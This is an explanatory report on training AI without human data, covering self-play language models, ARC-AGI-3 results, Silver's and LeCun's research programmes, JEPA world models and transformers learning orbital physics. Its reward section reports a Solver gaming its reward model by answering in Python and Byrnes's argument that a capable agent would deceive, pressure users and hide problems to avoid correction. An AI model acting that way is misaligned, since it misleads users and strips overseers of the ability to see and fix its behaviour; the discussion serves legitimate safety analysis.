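In 2025, several groups tried to bring self-play to language models under names such as "zero data". Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes small Python programs and turns them into puzzles, for example by hiding the output or the input. The solver tries to fill in the missing part, and running the code shows whether it succeeded. The proposer gets a higher reward for harder puzzles, but none for those the solver always or never gets right, because the model learns nothing from them.

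A version with seven billion parameters improved by about 10 percentage points on average across tests of mathematics and programming. It slightly outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, the gain depended on the size of the starting model, with about 6 points for three billion parameters and 13 for 14 billion. All of these were Qwen models, which Alibaba had pretrained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of code.

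R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, trains without the Python interpreter. A Challenger writes mathematics questions and gets the highest reward when a Solver's answers split about evenly between the most common answer and the rest. The Solver then trains on the most common answer as though it were correct. A small Qwen model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of most common answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but when most attempts share a mistake, the Solver trains on it.

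Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, extended the idea to ordinary requests, such as explaining something or planning a project. One model again plays both roles, in a game that they write as

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{Ch}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{Sol}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_{\text{Ch}},\, a \sim \pi_{\text{Sol}}(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q,a)\big]$$

The Challenger, $\pi_{\text{Ch}}$, is trained to write a request $q$ that produces a low reward, and the Solver, $\pi_{\text{Sol}}$, is trained to write an answer $a$ that produces a high one. The Challenger could win by writing nonsense, so the method penalises it for drifting from the original model. The game still degenerated in some runs. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not the user needed code. The researchers therefore added a second score, with the original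 model grading each exchange on points such as clarity and whether the user would probably like the style.

The self-play experiment started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used GPT-4o to compare each trained version's responses with the original model's. The original wins about a third of the time when compared with itself, and the other comparisons are ties or losses. The trained model won 40.6% of the time after self-play, nearly the same as the 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on requests from an existing dataset. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%. Most of that improvement came from one set of conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on another set that resembles what chatbot users ask.

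"Data-free" describes only the last stage of training. The Llama model had already gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, and the reward $R$ came from another network that had learned from preference data. In one published example, the Challenger asked for instructions to build a submarine that could reach a depth of 100 metres on one scuba tank. The Solver rightly questioned whether this was possible, but it gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times. A reward model that scores how good an answer seems may let such an error through, and neither player can measure water pressure. Kuba and colleagues accept that, without verifiable rewards, human knowledge of the physical world and the quality of the reward model's judgement limit their method.

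These methods reduce the need for human exercises, and Absolute Zero also reduces the need for human answers. That matters if good problems are running short. But the methods are poor evidence for learning without human data, because nobody has shown that they work when the model starts with random parameters. A random network acting as the proposer would almost never write a program that runs.

### Games without instructions

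If models that learn from text learn only what people have written about, they should do badly at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a coloured grid that come with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, and guess what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on efficiency, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit for it.

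The foundation released a preview in July 2025 and reported that frontier models scored 0%. The winner of the contest that followed, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It was a small image-processing network, not a language model, and it learned as it played which actions were likely to change the screen. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had visited and trained a network to estimate which ones were promising. For a few months, simple systems that learned from their own experience outperformed frontier models trained on human text.

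When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The foundation uses this harness to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a game. The 37-point gap therefore comes from the software around the model, and only the lower score is comparable with other companies' scores.

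The preview used different games and an earlier scoring method, so these figures cannot be used to measure Astra's lead over StochasticGoose. Contest entrants also had tiny budgets compared with OpenAI's. But the scores contradict the idea that a system that starts from human text cannot work out a new environment by acting in it. The source of this ability is less clear, because developers can build many similar games for reinforcement learning, and the scores do not reveal how much of this OpenAI or Anthropic did. If the models did practise this way, the result would be another success for learning from experience, though in models that began with human text.

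### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver is now trying to develop systems that don't start from human knowledge. At a conference in Heidelberg in September 2025, he said that giving a system existing human knowledge avoids the deepest question, which is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Harris reports that he illustrated this kind of learning with a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down.

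David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. The British government's investment programme, Sovereign AI (2026), also invested, as did the state-owned British Business Bank. Sovereign AI offers the start-ups it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google.

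The plan is stricter than the one Silver and Sutton published in 2025, which kept a small amount of human data as a guide. Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would learn everything from the consequences of its actions, without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026) summarises the reasoning: "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself". Language models produced proofs in 2026 that already count against the strictest reading of that claim.

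The company has hired people with experience in this kind of work. Three of the six senior researchers and managers who joined as cofounders in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, has also used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. But news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no published result from Ineffable, so the case for its method still depends mostly on games. Both investors' accounts are promotional, and neither explains what the teaching world would contain.

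That is a serious gap, because the system has to learn from its world what a language model learns from text. If people program that world, the system can discover only what follows from the rules they put in, as AlphaGo Zero did. That could still be a great deal, since every theorem follows from a few axioms, but it would not include arbitrary facts, such as the English word for a river. Artificial agents might well invent a language together, but to talk to people they would have to learn a human language, which requires human data.

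Silver's comparison with a baby has a similar weakness. A baby learns a lot by handling toys, but evolution has already shaped its brain and drives, and within a few years it is learning mostly from other people.

### Getting started, and how long it takes

A system with random parameters has almost no chance of solving a hard problem, unless the task rewards even clumsy behaviour, as Go does. Silver's best answer is a curriculum, in which the system masters easy tasks and applies what it has learned to slightly harder ones. AlphaProof did something like this with variations of hard problems, and DreamerV3's milestones serve the same purpose. No one has yet shown that a curriculum can lead from random actions to anything like scientific research, and people would have to decide which skills come first.

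Learning in the real world is also slow. On a panel at the Heidelberg conference, the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that even harmless physical experiments take time and money, while games of Go are almost free. Mistakes may be expensive too. His fellow panellist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a system learning by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider could melt the beam pipe. Silver replied that the method belongs in areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them before it makes a big one.

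These problems weaken the claim that starting without human data would be the better route, at least if "better" means sooner or cheaper. Pretraining is expensive, but it gives a model a rough command of thousands of subjects at once, whereas a system that starts from scratch has to learn each one from experience.

### Choosing what to reward

AlphaGo Zero's reward was simple because winning is the whole purpose of the game. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that no one knows how to write such a reward for a general-purpose agent. He made this argument in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. The missing reward worries him because he agrees with them that such agents could become extremely capable.

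Silver and Sutton suggest that a user's satisfaction could help adjust the agent's other rewards. Byrnes objects that a capable agent would look for any way to make the user report satisfaction, including deception and pressure as well as honest help. Language Self-Play's Solver, which answered in Python because the reward model gave those answers high scores, is a harmless example of the same problem. A more capable system would find better ways to exploit a badly specified reward.

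On safety, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that stop thinking in human ways may be harder to understand. But they argue that an agent that learns continually could notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it, and that developers could gradually correct a bad reward. For example, if an agent had the goal of making paperclips, signs of human concern could alter the goal before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also think that the slowness of real experience, though a drawback of their approach, would limit how quickly an agent could improve itself.

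Gradual correction works while people can see what is going wrong and the agent lets them change it. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to keep people from seeing problems and from changing it. An agent that expects to lose reward when people are alarmed can avoid alarming them either by behaving well or by hiding what it does. Silver and Sutton concede that their method does not guarantee perfect alignment, and they offer no experiment showing which of the two an agent would learn.

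Heavy reinforcement learning creates this risk in language models as well. But a language model has read a great deal about what people object to, even if this does not ensure that it will act accordingly. An agent with no human data would have to learn what people object to from their reactions to its behavior, including behavior it should never try even once.

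## World models learned from video and action

Yann LeCun also wants machines to learn the way babies do, but mostly by watching. David Silver's company plans to start without human data, whereas LeCun would replace text with video as the main training material and add a smaller amount of data on actions. LeCun's goal is a world model, which learns to predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could predict the result of a movement before making it.

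### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun thinks text records too little of the world, and he supports this with a short calculation. He repeated it in an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (November 2026). A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, he said, and almost all the text publicly available online amounts to 20 to 30 trillion. Each token takes about three bytes to store. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

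$$\text{text: } (20 \text{ to } 30)\times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a system also has to understand the real world.

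His arithmetic is correct, but he may underestimate the supply of text. Epoch AI's adjusted estimate is at least ten times his, and by his method, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 already come to 108 terabytes. If only the number of bytes mattered, language models would be about to catch up with four-year-olds, so his argument has to depend on what the bytes contain.

Bytes measure storage, which can be very different from information. At LeCun's flat rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for ten minutes takes in 1.2 gigabytes, as much as a few thousand books. Text is redundant too. OpenAI's model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 on held-out code could compress that code to about 1.1 bits per token, whereas LeCun counts 24. A fair comparison would also need an estimate of the information in what a child sees, which LeCun's calculation doesn't include.

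Children who are blind from birth grow up to be intelligent adults without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data, so intelligence does not require that much of it. Their development is still compatible with LeCun's view that intelligence needs contact with the world, because they hear, touch and move.

The opposite case is at least as hard for his view to explain. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) write that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have normal vision but struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. The three researchers argue that a language contains thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. For example, hardly anyone could invent number words, but almost everyone learns them easily, and people without them have trouble keeping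 track of exact quantities. A child who learns to talk gets these ideas without having to invent them, and so does a network that learns to predict text.

This makes text a much richer source than its size suggests. However, Lupyan and colleagues say that a language model learns the world through human eyes, which is close to the critics' complaint. If people never needed a word for some regularity in nature, text may contain little about it. Video has a corresponding gap, since a camera can't film abstractions such as prime numbers or legal duties.

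### Prediction without the pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. An encoder network turns a scene into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a predictor network estimates the embeddings of any hidden parts. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained the best-known version on video.

1. The software hides some patches of a video clip.
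2. The encoder turns the visible patches into embeddings.
3. The predictor receives those embeddings and the positions of the hidden patches, and estimates the hidden patches' embeddings.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, which gives the correct embeddings.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference:

$$\big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\rVert_1$$

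Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta_y$ marks the hidden positions, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of $\theta$, and "sg" means gradient descent does not adjust the target directly.

These two precautions prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same embedding, so the predictor is always right but the system learns nothing. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse more simply, with a second term in the loss that makes the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

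JEPA models predict embeddings because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. Suppose that in a clip of a ball rolling past a tree in the wind, the ball's path accounts for 20 bits of uncertainty and the leaves for 10,000. A model that has to predict every pixel could learn the ball's path perfectly and reduce its total loss by only 0.2%. A JEPA encoder can leave the leaves out of its embeddings. Language models have to predict every token, but this matters less for text because writers have already left out most of this kind of detail.

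Discarding information is also a risk. The encoder learns what to discard before anyone gives the system a task, and a planner can't use information that the embeddings don't contain.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites research suggesting that predicting in the encoded space is important to JEPA's usefulness for planning, and a study which found that models learn features relevant to action by predicting, not by reconstructing what they have already seen. But predicting pixels can be a useful first step. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple trained an encoder to predict pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict the first one's embeddings. The second network outperformed V-JEPA 2's encoders on standard video tests.

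### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Most of it came from YouTube, including a large collection of tutorials. People chose what to film, but objects in real footage fall the same way whatever the people filming believe about gravity, so video passes on fewer human errors about physics than text does. Some video still shows false physics, as cartoons do, and the researchers filtered the YouTube collection partly to reduce cartoons and similar material.

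Watching videos does not teach a system what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The recordings included the arm's movements but no rewards, and the researchers did not separate successful attempts from failures. Unlike a system that learns by imitation, which needs good examples, a world model can also learn from failures such as a dropped cup.

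To use the model, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system encodes this picture as $z_g$ and the current view as $z_k$, and looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

where $s_k$ is the arm's current position. It tries out hundreds of possibilities in prediction, keeps those that end closest to the goal, samples new ones near them and repeats. The arm then makes the first movement, the camera takes another picture, and planning starts again.

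The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with objects that were also new to it. The table compares its success rate with that of Octo, a model that learns robot control by imitation. Each rate is based on 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
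| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a system can learn a lot about the physical world by watching and then need very little practice. The training resembles a language model's, with a long stage of passive prediction followed by a short stage that makes the model useful. The evidence gives less support to Silver's plan for systems to learn everything from experience.

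Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan for the same arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it. However, Cosmos is a much larger model, and the researchers believed they were the first to use it for robot control. The result shows that planning with embeddings takes far less computation, but it is weaker evidence that generating video teaches a model less about the world.

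The robot needed a lot of help from the researchers. They tried camera positions by hand until one worked, and for the pick-and-place tasks they supplied pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The model's predictions also got less accurate the further ahead they extended, which is the same weakness LeCun attributes to language models in his compounding-error argument.

In March 2026, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues released a successor, *V-JEPA 2.1*, trained with a loss that also includes visible patches, which helps the model keep track of where things are. They report that the success rate for grasping with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points, which is a large gain in less than a year, though grasping is still a long way from general intelligence.

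### Physical common sense

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to test AI models with 1,416 computer-generated videos. In some, an object disappears, changes shape, jumps to a new place or passes through something solid. For models that predict video, the researchers measured surprise as prediction error, which should be higher when something impossible happens. They asked language models that accept video whether the events were plausible. Random guessing scores 50%.

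| | Original IntPhys (simple scenes) | IntPhys 2 (realistic scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

In the simple scenes, models trained on video scored far higher than Gemini, as LeCun would expect. In realistic scenes with moving cameras, this advantage almost disappeared, and every model scored close to chance. The true scores may be even lower, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs. V-JEPA 2 had seen more video than any child, so a lack of visual data probably doesn't explain its low score.

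In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of training video matters. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In the same tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and a model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%.

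The experiment directly but incompletely tests the idea that a child's view of the world teaches physics. The recordings are about 3% of LeCun's 16,000 hours, and they leave out what the children were doing with their hands. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn partly by connecting what they see with how they move, so they recommend adding data on actions. Their recommendation fits the second half of LeCun's programme but weakens his calculation, which counts only visual input.

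Most of these scores are for models from 2025, and some newer models may do better. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) argues that models can reason about physics in video as accurately as people while using different strategies. If so, a high score would not show that a model expects solid objects to stay solid in an unfamiliar setting.

### Whether video generators learn physical laws

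A model can also predict familiar scenes well without having learned the law that governs them. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training video generators on simulated balls that moved, collided and fell according to simple laws. The generators were very accurate when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the training range, but they made large errors outside it, and bigger networks and more training clips did not fix the problem. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example, so a ball with an unfamiliar speed might drift towards a familiar speed.

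A system that had learned the law of uniform motion would handle any speed, because the law is the same at every speed. The failure is similar to the one described in the ceiling claim about text, but here no human opinions were involved. Training on video instead of text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will get beyond its data. The generators did improve at new combinations of familiar objects when their training clips included more varied combinations. Commercial generators train on far more varied footage, so they should encounter fewer situations outside their range, but scientific discovery often depends on those situations.

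Video generators still make many physical mistakes. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks involving mechanics, light, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. It scored 1,280 videos by measuring what happened in them, whereas many earlier tests used another model to judge the videos. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. *The Flip Test* (November 2026) concludes that video world models fail to learn the state of the world they depict.

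Video generators can contain some knowledge of physics even when their videos break its rules. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested for this knowledge by training small classifiers on the internal activity of three generators to tell possible events from impossible ones. On IntPhys 2, the classifiers were right roughly 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of event. V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders fell in the same range, so on this test predicting embeddings had no overall advantage over generating video.

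### A proof, and the data it requires

LeCun and two colleagues have since worked out conditions under which a JEPA model must learn the true state of the world. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their paper, released in May. The paper is about LeJEPA, a version that combines prediction with a term that makes the embeddings Gaussian. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what the camera sees. If those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and change over time in a certain regular way, LeJEPA recovers them, apart from a possible rotation of the axes. Planning with the learned variables then gives the same actions as planning with the real ones. For worlds that change in this way, the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee.

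The researchers tested the result on images of a simulated arm with two joints. The model recovered the joint angles with a score of about 0.95 out of 1 when the training data covered the arm's possible positions evenly, but it never scored above 0.5 when the data came from an arm trained to reach goals.

That second result is a problem for the whole approach, because most real data record purposeful actions. People in videos do things for a reason, and a child reaches for a cup far more often than for the empty air next to it. A robot could explore more evenly, but only by spending time on movements that achieve nothing, some of which would break things. A model trained on millions of hours of ordinary video is therefore not guaranteed to find the real variables, although the theorem does not show that learning from purposeful data must fail.

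### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to found the Paris-based AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within three months. According to Transformer, AMI hopes that models of cause and effect will eventually help with abstract work too, such as breaking the goal of entering a new market into smaller steps. A robot arm that needs pictures of its intermediate goals is only a small start towards such planning.

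In September, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. LeCun has continued to publish, but it is hard to tell which results, if any, belong to AMI. *LeWorldModel* lists him under New York University and his co-authors under universities and Samsung. Tech Times attributes the May proof to his research group, and the two co-authors it names work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Brown University. AMI has therefore not yet given outsiders a large model to compare with the leading language models.

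### Whether the two routes will merge

LeCun's calculation is about systems trained only on text, which the leading companies no longer build. Gemini and its rivals accept images, and some accept video. These models also act through tools, by running code or operating a browser, and observe the results, much as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Researchers are also starting with video models and adding language. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with eight billion parameters, using 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. The combined model set new records for its size on several tests of questions about videos. In a separate comparison, they paired the same language model with different encoders. V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without text, gave better results on average than three leading image encoders, two of which had learned from captions.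 The researchers would also like people to be able to give their robot goals in words, which also requires a language model.

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, goes further in *Atlas* (2026) by training one model from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. People usually see the company's work as an alternative to language models, but this model also learns from text.

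LeCun could reply that adding video to a language model leaves its basic method unchanged. On this view, a system that predicts every next token still spends capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves, and has no separate world model for comparing possible actions. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun defended the view that language models are a dead end at a Paris conference in July 2026. If the leading systems come to combine text, video and action, he will have been wrong about that, though right that text is not enough.

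His evidence so far supports the claim of a better route only for planning physical movements, which takes less computation when a model predicts embeddings. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct way to test the claim for general intelligence would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They expect the networks trained without language to match the intelligence of animals but to struggle with analogies and with other people's beliefs. A large AMI model trained on little or no text would test that prediction.

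## Whether prediction from text or data yields the laws of physics

Critics of human data often choose physics as their test, partly because a physical law covers situations nobody has recorded. A robot only needs to predict where a falling cup will land, but a physicist also wants the law behind the fall. Experiments also settle disputes in physics, even when the results contradict the textbooks, and they have overturned theories that almost every expert believed. Simulators can produce practically unlimited data too, but only where people already know which equations to program.

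A network could learn to predict the orbits of planets, as Johannes Kepler did, without learning the law of gravitation that explains them. In the early 1600s, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where Mars will be next year. Isaac Newton's later law of gravitation explains the ellipses, as well as tides, comets and falling apples.

### A transformer trained on orbits

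Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for this gap in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million sequences, each of up to ten planets orbiting a star, and converted the positions into 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, the way a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

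The researchers then checked whether the network had learned Newton's law,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $F$ is the force between planet and star, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on some of the true forces and had it predict the rest. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the forces, and the network predicted the others badly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

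$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

The first leaves out distance. When a simple model received the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the test could be passed.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why the network failed. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, then fine-tuned them to reproduce the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. Next-token training does little to make a network distinguish between situations in which the same things can happen next.

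The force test may be flawed because a light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network cannot infer the strength of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The implied law, $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, was still wrong.

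The network's training data was generated from Newton's law and contained no human text or misconceptions, yet the network did not learn the law. The failure is therefore evidence against next-token prediction as a way of discovering laws, not against human writing as a source. Text has an advantage here, since a language model can learn Newton's law from a single line in an encyclopedia.

### How a different design led to forces

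In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that particular design choices caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Every token starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly, and a network without an accurate spatial map cannot calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

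Liu and colleagues fed the network ordinary coordinates instead. At first its small errors built up until the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted better than the best token-based version, but it still relied on geometry, fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler would have done.

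The change that produced forces was to let the network see only the last two positions. Newton's law needs no more than that. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $M$ is the star's mass, then approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{\lVert \vec r_i\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. The experiment uses $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. With these values, if a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places for a circular orbit.

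Liu and colleagues then measured how accurately a linear formula could read forces and ellipses from the network's internal activity.

| Positions the network could see | Forces ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So a transformer can develop something like Newton's solution without anyone programming the law of gravity into it. But people chose the two-position limit because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The network that was given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses, as Kepler did, over the one that developed something like Newton's solution.

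Their test was also easier because every star had the same mass, whereas the stars in the original experiment ranged from half the sun's mass to five times it. When the mass can vary, two positions are not enough to predict the next one, because they don't determine the mass. In the example above, a star twice as massive would bring the planet to 0.940 on the first coordinate instead of 0.980.

Vafa and colleagues tested how a network behaves on a new task, because a quantity can be read from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. Liu and colleagues instead tested whether quantities could be read from the activity, and they acknowledge that this requires knowing what to look for. A physicist investigating an unknown force would not know which quantities to look for.

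### Models that have read only old books

In Silver and Sutton's historical example, a system trained on the thought of 300 years ago explains the world through Newtonian mechanics. Researchers can now partly test this by training a language model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about later physics. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

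*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists the sizes and cut-off dates of several small models of this kind. The last column here adds a discovery made after each cut-off.

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | A later discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | The electron (1897) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | Planck's energy quanta (1900) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | Special relativity (1905) |
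| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | General relativity (1915) |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | The neutron (1932) |

None of them is known to have rediscovered a major theory. In the most direct attempt, a project called Machina Mirabilis, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a *Nature* report on the results. Hla described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics texts.

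This is what Silver and Sutton would predict, but the models are too weak for their failures to be much evidence. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of them in *Introducing talkie*. It trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3, and much of the text is full of scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that enough old text survives to build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model at that level would not be expected to invent relativity, even with modern physics texts in its training data.

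A success would also be hard to trust, because modern knowledge leaks into the models. Old books often have new introductions and footnotes, and some files carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie contains information about the Second World War and the United Nations. In the model description *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the training data for his standard version included some text from after 1900, so he trained a stricter one. Later training can add modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they accept that this influenced talkie's behaviour.

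They did find modest evidence that such models can go beyond their text. Given a few example programs in Python, a language from 1991, their models can sometimes write a new one. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, but the success rate rises slowly with model size.

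### The leap to general relativity

A bigger date-limited model might still fail if language models lack some ability that Einstein had. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that they lack one. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into induction, which finds general rules in many observations, deduction, which works out what follows from given rules, and abduction, which proposes a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produced general relativity.

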